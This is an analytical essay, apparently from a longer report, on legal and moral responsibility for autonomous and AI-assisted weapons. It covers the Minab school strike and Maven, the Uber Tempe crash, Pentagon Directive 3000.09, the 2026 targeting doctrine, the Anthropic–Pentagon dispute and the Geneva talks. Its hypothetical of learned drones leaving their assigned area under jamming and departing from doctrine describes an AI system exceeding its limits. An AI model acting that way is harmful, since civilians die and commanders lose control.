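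State responsibility does not depend on finding a guilty individual. Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and customary law requires reparation, but only for violations. According to Just Security, the United States considers an attack lawful if it rests on a reasonable, good-faith view of the target. On that view, the relatives of people killed by a reasonable mistake would be owed nothing. Even when a violation is clear, relatives may have no court that will hear their claim. The United States often makes condolence payments instead, without admitting wrongdoing.

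Suing the manufacturer is no easier, at least in American courts. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, relatives of the victims sued both the government and companies that helped build the ship's Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the case because US law bars claims against the government arising from combat in wartime, and the court extended this protection to the companies. In 1996 the government agreed to pay $61.8 million for the victims' families, without accepting liability.

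The Supreme Court gave contractors another defence in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). It protects those who follow reasonably precise specifications that the government has approved, provided they warn it of dangers it doesn't know about. This defence might not cover a learned agent's unexpected behaviour, because no official considered or approved that behaviour. The bar on combat claims would probably still protect the company.

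Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed "war torts" to fill this gap. A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer owes compensation, whether or not anyone committed a crime. In 2016 she argued that states should be strictly liable for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons, so victims would not have to prove fault. In *War Torts* (2022) she extended the idea to civilian harm from any act in war, lawful or unlawful, whatever the weapon.

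Strict liability also changes what a state has reason to buy. Suppose its drones wrongly kill 20 civilians a year and it owes $1 million for each death. A classifier that halved the deaths would save $10 million a year, so it would be worth buying for $5 million. If the state owes nothing unless somebody was careless, the same classifier may look like a waste of money. But a rich state might treat compensation as a cost of fighting, and no court currently has the power to make it pay. The proposal therefore works better as a supplement to criminal law than as a replacement for it.

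### The moral crumple zone

Sparrow fears that nobody will take the blame, but the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish expects the wrong person to take it. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account (2019), the moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the system and its maker at the expense of the nearest operator.

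The first killing of a pedestrian by a self-driving test car is a good test case for this question. In March 2018 an Uber car with one safety driver on board hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movements, which it needed to predict her path. Uber had built in a one-second delay before emergency braking, disabled the car's original automatic braking whenever its own system was driving, and stopped putting a second employee in each car.

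In 2019, prosecutors said they had found no basis for charging the company. They charged the safety driver with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The people who had designed the system and its supervision faced no charges.

This fits Elish's account, except that the driver did have some control. She had been looking at her phone, and investigators concluded that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. She deserved some blame, but the blame was divided unfairly. The investigators also criticised Uber for failing to guard against inattention, which is a predictable effect of sitting for hours in a car that drives itself.

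The military record is less consistent. The Vincennes crew were the nearest operators, and they misread accurate data, yet the Navy disciplined nobody and later decorated the captain for his period in command. A force that investigates its own people may protect them, even where a company might have good reason to let an employee take the blame. The risk of a military crumple zone is clearest when an operator has a veto she can't use in time, because on paper she controls every strike and is therefore easy to blame.

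### The Minab inquiry

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which monitors civilian casualties, lists at least 157 dead, most of them children. Other counts reach 175. Video and missile fragments indicate that the missiles were US Tomahawks. By June the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

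The school building had once been part of that base. Just Security reports that a fence separated the two at some point between 2013 and 2016, and that the school had its own entrances, brightly painted walls and a sports field. According to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in the Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, an analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database, which still listed a Revolutionary Guard facility. Officers at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, then built the target from outdated data.

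Several later checks could have caught the error. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which draws on the same investigation, reports that the Maven targeting software had cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. No one from the teams that look for risks to civilians reviewed the site, and Kumar cites ProPublica's finding that the Pentagon had dismantled 90% of those teams under Hegseth. Military lawyers also review targets, but Just Security notes that a review based on the old label would not have exposed the mistake.

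The crew who fired the missiles probably knew little beyond the coordinates. The analyst knew that the site had changed but didn't choose targets, and the officers who chose the target apparently didn't know. Senior officials had cut the staff whose job was to find such errors. Blame spread this widely looks like the shared responsibility that Schulzke describes, which has the weakness that each person's share may seem small beside the result. It differs from the gap that Matthias described, because an old database entry was enough to cause the mistake without a machine doing anything unpredictable.

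**What part did AI play?** No published evidence establishes that AI selected the school or that a model's mistake caused the strike. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and human error was more probable. Officials later told Bloomberg that staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or contradictory intelligence. These accounts are compatible, since people can rely too much on software that works as designed. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* also finds no evidence that an AI system independently decided on the attack.

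Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data or for finding faults in them, The Free Press Journal reports. It also said there was no evidence that its software had caused the strike. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was responsible for the data. If staff expected the software to do a check that the contract left to them, nobody may have done it. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, according to one person familiar with the matter.

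**Was anyone reckless?** In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. It concluded that the US was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission also said the US had relied on unverified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This explanation differs from that of an old database entry, although both could be true. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission found the school building had been targeted intentionally. "Intentionally" here means that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, not that anyone set out to attack a school. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite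 possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

The mission attributed recklessness to "the US", but a criminal court would have to find that a particular person was reckless. Bo (2026), in *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, thinks the failures were so apparent that the targeting staff could hardly deny having accepted the risk. According to Just Security, there is no sign that anyone in the chain knew the building was a school. A response it published to more than 100 legal experts who had raised possible recklessness also stresses that nothing indicates an intention to attack a school.

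Bo's inference seems too quick. The failure to make an easy check is strong evidence of carelessness, but weaker evidence of what the staff were thinking. If they believed that Maven would flag an outdated entry, they may not have been aware of the risk. Trust in the software could then reduce an officer's guilt while increasing the danger to the school. A force can remove this excuse by telling users in writing which checks the software doesn't perform, so that an officer who skips one knows what she is risking.

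The Pentagon's inquiry is a 15-6 administrative investigation, which usually involves sworn statements or interviews and can lead to discipline, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The head of Central Command ordered it, and a general from outside the command led it. Lawmakers say the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command has kept it since, Egypt Independent reports. In October the Pentagon said the investigation was still under way, while The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials planned to withhold the findings until after the elections. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force the Pentagon to release them.

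The type of inquiry also affects what investigators can find. The Army's investigation of an Iranian drone attack that killed six US soldiers in Kuwait the next day recommended no discipline. An official told the Associated Press that investigators had looked for facts and circumstances, and that looking for wrongdoing would have required a different approach (WSOC-TV, *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses*). Kumar argues that a 15-6 investigation can't by itself satisfy a state's duties to prosecute war crimes and compensate victims.

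### Four people and a farm truck

Suppose an inquiry into the deaths at the bridge establishes what four people knew. The trainer had seen the drones leave their assigned area in 40 of 2,000 simulated missions under jamming. He reported this and recommended that units enter a boundary before each launch. The approving official cleared the drones on that condition but, with a deadline approaching, left it out of the manual. The commander expected jamming that night and knew that none of her eleven exercises had included any, but she didn't ask how the drones would behave. The operator, a corporal, launched them from a tablet on her order and pressed the recall button when the link failed, but the button couldn't work without the link.

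The corporal was nearest to the drones and had the least control over them. If the inquiry found that he had "failed to maintain supervision", he would be a clear example of a moral crumple zone. He owes the inquiry an account of what he saw and did, but he doesn't deserve punishment.

The trainer found the fault, reported it and suggested a remedy. He would share the blame only if he kept quiet after learning that the warning had disappeared.

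The commander has a partial excuse, because the manual should have warned her. But she knew that jamming was likely and that she had never seen the drones fly while jammed. A reasonable commander would probably have asked how they would behave, or kept them on the ground until the platoon needed them. Her failure to do either might support a charge of dereliction, although an inquiry should consider how little time she had and the danger to her soldiers in the river. Article 28 wouldn't apply, because the incident involved no crime for her to prevent.

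The official bears the most responsibility. He knew that the drones strayed in 2% of jammed missions, and he removed the precaution against it. Over 100 independent jammed missions, the chance that they stray at least once is about 87%, and he should have considered that figure because he was approving the whole fleet. If he also understood that straying drones might attack civilians, a tribunal that accepts recklessness could convict him. A court applying the Rome Statute's stricter standard probably could not, since he neither wanted the deaths nor knew that they would follow. The state should compensate the families in any case, because it failed to take feasible precautions when it did not pass on the warning.

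Now suppose all four had done their jobs. The drones flew 2,000 simulated missions and 300 live ones under jamming without straying, the manual was complete, and the commander entered the boundary. Then an unusual reflection from the river corrupted the drones' position data and sent them over the village. Nobody was careless, so nobody deserves punishment, and on the American view of reasonable mistakes the state may not even owe compensation. This is a real responsibility gap, but under a war-torts rule the state would at least pay the families, and a senior officer who had accepted responsibility in advance could explain the deaths to them and resign.

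The gap would soon close, because once investigators had identified the reflection, everyone responsible for the drones would know about the danger. An official who let the same version fly near another river the following week could no longer say that nobody had foreseen what it might do.

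## What do governments require now, and what have they failed to agree?

No treaty specifically regulates autonomous weapons. The law of armed conflict covers every attack, whatever the weapon, but the rules on building, approving and using learned agents come mostly from national policies, which each government can change by itself. The United States has been revising its policy since June 2026, and diplomats in Geneva have spent the year arguing about whether to negotiate international rules.

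### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued its first policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies to everyone in the Pentagon who designs, buys, tests, fields or uses an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. It does not apply to the CIA, and it affects companies only through their contracts. It also excludes cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed vehicles and anything that isn't a weapon system. It therefore doesn't seem to cover a decision-support system like Maven, even when officers strike the targets Maven suggests.

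A weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator selects the individual target or a specific group of targets, such as one formation of tanks. It is autonomous if the operator chooses only a type of target, such as a model of tank. The drones at the bridge were autonomous by this test, because the company commander had cleared them to strike any mortar crew on the far bank.

Most new autonomous weapons must pass two senior reviews:

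1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the design. They check that it leaves room for human judgment, keeps engagements within a suitable time and area, and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also check the test plans and a preliminary legal review.
2. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The reviewers check that testers used realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and that engineers can quickly correct unintended behaviour. They also check that the force will monitor the weapon and that lawyers have finished their review.

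Some weapons don't need senior review. A Phalanx is exempt because an operator supervises it while it defends a ship against missiles. The drones at the bridge would need the review because they attack people and are not defending a base or vehicle. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need, but not the separate requirements to test the weapon and review its legality.

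A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. The directive gives no measure of "substantially". If engineers retrain the drones to cope with jamming, officials could disagree about whether the result is a correction or a new algorithm. The reviewers could avoid this disagreement by approving a range of changes in advance, as lawyers could in an Article 36 review.

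Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the review restrains the Pentagon. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through it. The Pentagon may have had no weapon that needed the review, or officials may have kept classifying weapons as semi-autonomous or exempt. This information predates the current directive and the war in Ukraine.

### What "appropriate" leaves open

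The directive mainly requires designers to build weapons that let users exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't define "appropriate" or ban any kind of weapon. It also doesn't require a human to approve each strike, so a commander may exercise her judgment just once, when she decides to launch.

It does require the weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If the weapon can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator. At the bridge, the drones could not get more input because their link was jammed, so they should have broken off when they crossed the road. But nobody had entered the road as a boundary, so the drones had no limit there.

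The Pentagon's AI principles, which the directive incorporates, also call for a way to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. When communications are jammed, this helps only if the system can shut itself off without a signal from the operator.

Horowitz, who oversaw the rewriting of the directive, told the interviewer Jordan Schneider that people often misunderstand what it covers. It governs how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons. Separate guidance, which lawyers wrote to reflect treaty obligations, determines whether a human is substantively involved in a decision to use force. Rewriting the directive would therefore not remove a commander's legal duties, but it could let the Pentagon field weapons that make those duties harder to meet.

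A flexible standard makes sense because firing a ship's gun at missiles takes less judgment per shot than firing from a drone over a village. Its drawback is that it sets no minimum. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic objected in 2023 that the directive could facilitate the development of autonomous weapons instead of controlling it. The directive gives developers a route to approval, which is a fault only if such weapons should not exist or if reviewers approve them too easily.

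### The missing revision

President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* reports that the Pentagon had not released a new version by late September. None appears to have become public since, so the 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can read. The Pentagon doesn't publish all its policies, so a newer version could exist.

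The memorandum gives some idea of what the update should contain. It requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", where controllable means that people can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Under a strict reading, a drone that has lost its link is not controllable, because nobody can monitor or correct it. The Pentagon could require such drones to stop when they lose contact, or it could accept corrections made after the mission as sufficient. The second reading would allow far more weapons but would not protect the people below the drone during that mission.

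Commanders also remain accountable under the memorandum, but that passage concerns civil liberties and privacy and does not address who is accountable for a wrongful strike.

Outsiders have also proposed changes. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the directive's definitions. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that humans retain authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). If the provision became law, a later defence secretary could not remove it by rewriting a directive. However, "authority" could mean approving each strike or only approving the launch, so courts and military lawyers would face the same kind of dispute over its meaning as over "appropriate" in the directive.

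### The revised targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures by which US forces decide what to attack. It did not announce the change. Bloomberg saw the text and reported, in an article carried by NDTV, that it includes a new chapter on the future of targeting. The chapter describes current systems as "human in the loop", meaning a human initiates each action, and describes an expected shift to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that future wars may require completely autonomous systems.

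The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and says automation can't replace human thinking. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but does not provide any. Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, and for obeying the law and the rules of engagement, whatever tools they use.

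A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is consistent with the doctrine if the official was describing the present and the chapter describes the future. But the doctrine foresees humans only monitoring, which would put them on the loop rather than in it, and the official's assurance would then no longer be true.

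The revision shows a weakness in judging agents by doctrine. Suppose two drones each find a mortar. The first asks for approval to attack, while the second announces its attack and proceeds unless somebody stops it within 30 seconds. Only the first follows what the doctrine describes as current practice. If a later edition adopts the practice that the doctrine foresees, the second drone will become aligned with doctrine, even though its software will be unchanged and the people near the mortar will be no safer. Officers may also start to complain that the first drone is too slow. A force should therefore test its agents separately against the law and the rules of engagement, and not treat a good score for doctrine as evidence that an agent is safe.

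Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires the heads of US combatant commands to use autonomous weapons in line with their testing, operator training, doctrine, and tactics, techniques and procedures. If an agent has learned to act in ways that depart from doctrine and a command keeps using it, the command may be breaking this policy even if every attack is lawful. To comply, it would have to restrain the agent or get the doctrine changed.

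Engineers will also find the cautious passages hard to use. The warning about over-reliance is addressed to staff, and an agent can't follow it for them. A headquarters would have to turn it into a procedure, such as a minimum time for reviewing each target. Researchers outside the Pentagon can't test an agent against the new edition, because the latest public version dates from 2018.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

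The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about who may decide that a model is unfit for a task. Anthropic had supplied Claude for use on classified networks. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted contract terms that allowed every lawful use. Anthropic refused two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. He did not reject such weapons permanently.

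The Pentagon said it had no plans for either use. It objected that existing law and policy already governed what the armed forces could do, and that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations they could carry out. The president then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other defence contractors.

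Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under another law while it considered the case. Both rulings were provisional, and neither settled whether a supplier may limit how an army uses its model.

Both sides had a reasonable concern. A developer knows things about its model's failures that a buyer may not, and refusing to sell the model for a task it performs badly is a normal engineering precaution. But voters can remove a government that misuses weapons, and they have no such power over a company. A supplier's limits could also cause problems during a war if officers had to ask the supplier's lawyers whether an operation was allowed.

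In his interview with Schneider, Horowitz said the disagreement depends on what one assumes about the Pentagon. If it follows the law and its own rules, the remaining question is when a weapon is ready. He thinks commanders have strong reasons to get this right because their lives depend on their weapons. That incentive is strongest for faults that endanger their own troops. A platoon may consider a drone reliable because it protects them, even if it sometimes hits a farm truck.

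The June memorandum supports the Pentagon's position. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Constantin (2026), in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*, describes this as stripping vendors of the ability to disable deployed systems. The memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, although agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year.

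The rule prevents a contract dispute from leaving a unit without its planning tool during an evacuation, but it could also delay the correction of a fault. If a developer discovers at midnight that a new version sometimes swaps two digits in a map reference, the memorandum bars the developer from withdrawing that version without the government's approval. The contract should therefore name an official who can approve the withdrawal within minutes. It should also require the developer to report such faults. Companies may report fewer of them if they fear losing contracts for being difficult.

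### Britain, NATO and China

Other governments use similar words but ask different things of a commander. JSP 936, the British defence ministry's November 2024 directive on dependable AI, turns the ministry's 2022 ethical principles into duties for the teams that develop and use AI. These include risk assessments and a named senior officer for responsible AI in each major part of the ministry. NATO's members adopted six principles of responsible use in 2021. China set out its position on autonomous weapons in a 2022 working paper for the UN talks.

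| Text | Status | What it asks of a commander |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Binding policy inside the Pentagon | Use the weapon as tested and approved, with appropriate care |
| British JSP 936 and the principles behind it | Binding policy inside the defence ministry | Understand the system well enough for her role, and know who is responsible for each risk and how humans keep control |
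| NATO principles | Political commitment | Use AI lawfully and with care, with clear human responsibility, and be able to disengage or deactivate it |
| Chinese working paper | Negotiating position | Keep the weapon under human control and be able to suspend it at any time |

British policy may help most after an accident, because it requires people to settle who is responsible for each part of a system before anyone uses it. In the farm truck case, investigators would want to know who was responsible for passing on the trainer's warning. Under the British approach, that person's name should already be on file. Britain also requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets, but setting the weapon's limits in advance can meet this requirement. The American standard is similar on this point.

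NATO's principles leave the details to each member, so a British battalion and an American one in the same force could both comply while using different rules for the same type of drone. The force's commander would need a common order on what the drones do when they lose their communications links.

China's position seems stricter in one respect. It calls an autonomous weapon acceptable only if humans can suspend it at any time, and the jammed drones at the bridge would fail that test. But it lists five features of unacceptable weapons: they are lethal, act without human control throughout the task, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and evolve by learning in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, hardly any weapon is. On that reading, the drones are neither acceptable nor unacceptable, because their policy is frozen and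 they don't evolve. China's position also comes from a negotiating paper, which doesn't show what orders Chinese officers receive.

### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. An expert group's mandate, quoted by the campaign alliance Stop Killer Robots (2026), was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026. These elements would bind nobody but could become the basis of a treaty. Before the last session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) urged governments to keep the draft as a baseline, above all its description of what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system.

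The group agreed its text in early September, and The Express Tribune (2026) reports that the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement on 5 September. According to a Washington Post investigation relayed by IANS, US and Russian diplomats had spent nearly 15 hours on the final day cutting the text. The Post relied on documents and on three people familiar with the closed sessions. The two delegations brought about ten legal experts each, and Glavcom, also drawing on the Post, adds that they made changes too quickly for smaller delegations to respond.

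They removed:

- the requirement that the weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner;
- the requirement to consider ethics when using them;
- the requirement that a human review military targets identified by AI before an attack.

Human Rights Watch (2026) says the final text also lost its references to explainability, traceability, and the design and development of the weapons. But the organization found some positive elements in the text, which still describes lethal autonomous weapon systems, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and restricts systems that can't comply.

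Some of the deleted words resemble what the United States requires of itself. Directive 3000.09 calls for weapons that function as anticipated and for technology that relevant personnel can audit and explain, and "traceable" and "reliable" are two of the Pentagon's five AI principles. American diplomats may have objected less to these standards than to letting other countries hold the United States to them. A government can waive or rewrite its own policy, but other states could accuse it of breaking an international rule. This explanation doesn't cover human review of each target, which the directive has never required.

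Support for a treaty grew during the autumn. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* puts the number at 98 halfway through the review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing the Guardian, puts the final number above 100 and says Ukraine was among the states that supported or were open to a protocol. Ukraine's position is notable because it is using these weapons in a war and has more reason than most countries to want them.

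Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed to start negotiating rules. The conference works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. On 21 November, after talks through the night, the parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible instrument by 2028, without deciding whether it would be legally binding (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but acknowledged that the secretary-general had wanted a binding deal this year.

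### Should the rules be binding?

Supporters of a treaty say that national policies are too easy to change and that armies will resist limits on weapons they already depend on. The June memorandum supports the first point, since one signature was enough to order a rewrite of the American rules. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups argue that autonomous weapons erode accountability and ask for a one-year mandate to negotiate bans on some and controls on others.

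The ICRC (2026) proposes more specific rules, which would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly and restrict the others to objectives that are military by nature. A tank is military by nature, but a farm truck becomes a lawful target only if somebody uses it for military purposes. Under these rules, nobody could have cleared the drones at the bridge to hunt mortar crews. The drones could perhaps have attacked the mortars themselves, but a crew standing beside one would have been in much the same danger.

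Russia and the United States argue that existing law is sufficient. It already forbids attacks on civilians and on soldiers who have surrendered, whatever the weapon. One reply, given in a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, is that this law binds states and individuals, not machines, and so may leave gaps in accountability. This is only partly convincing, because a treaty would also bind states and individuals. It would close a gap only if it gave somebody a new duty, such as testing every retrained version, keeping logs or compensating victims. Few duties of this kind remain in the text agreed in September.

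Opponents also worry about losing an advantage. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejects international control of AI and intends to keep its technological lead, Glavcom reports. A general who expects the enemy to cheat will not want to give up a weapon that works under jamming. Cheating would be hard to detect because, although inspectors can count missiles, a drone that waits for approval may look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update can quickly turn one into the other.

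This is a more serious objection to relying on a treaty for security than to having one. States banned blinding lasers in 1995 without a system of inspection, and those lasers have not become a regular weapon of war. Armies gave up little under that ban, however, because they had other ways to stop an enemy soldier. A drone that can attack without a radio link is much harder to replace, as the Ukrainian front has shown.

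Supporters could leave the consensus process and negotiate elsewhere, as the states that banned antipersonnel mines did in 1997. They would probably get a stronger text, but Russia and the United States would be unlikely to join. Such a treaty could still influence what companies sell and what allies permit in joint operations. It would not bind Russia, whose drone killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. Some members might also leave once they felt threatened, as recent departures from the mine treaty suggest.
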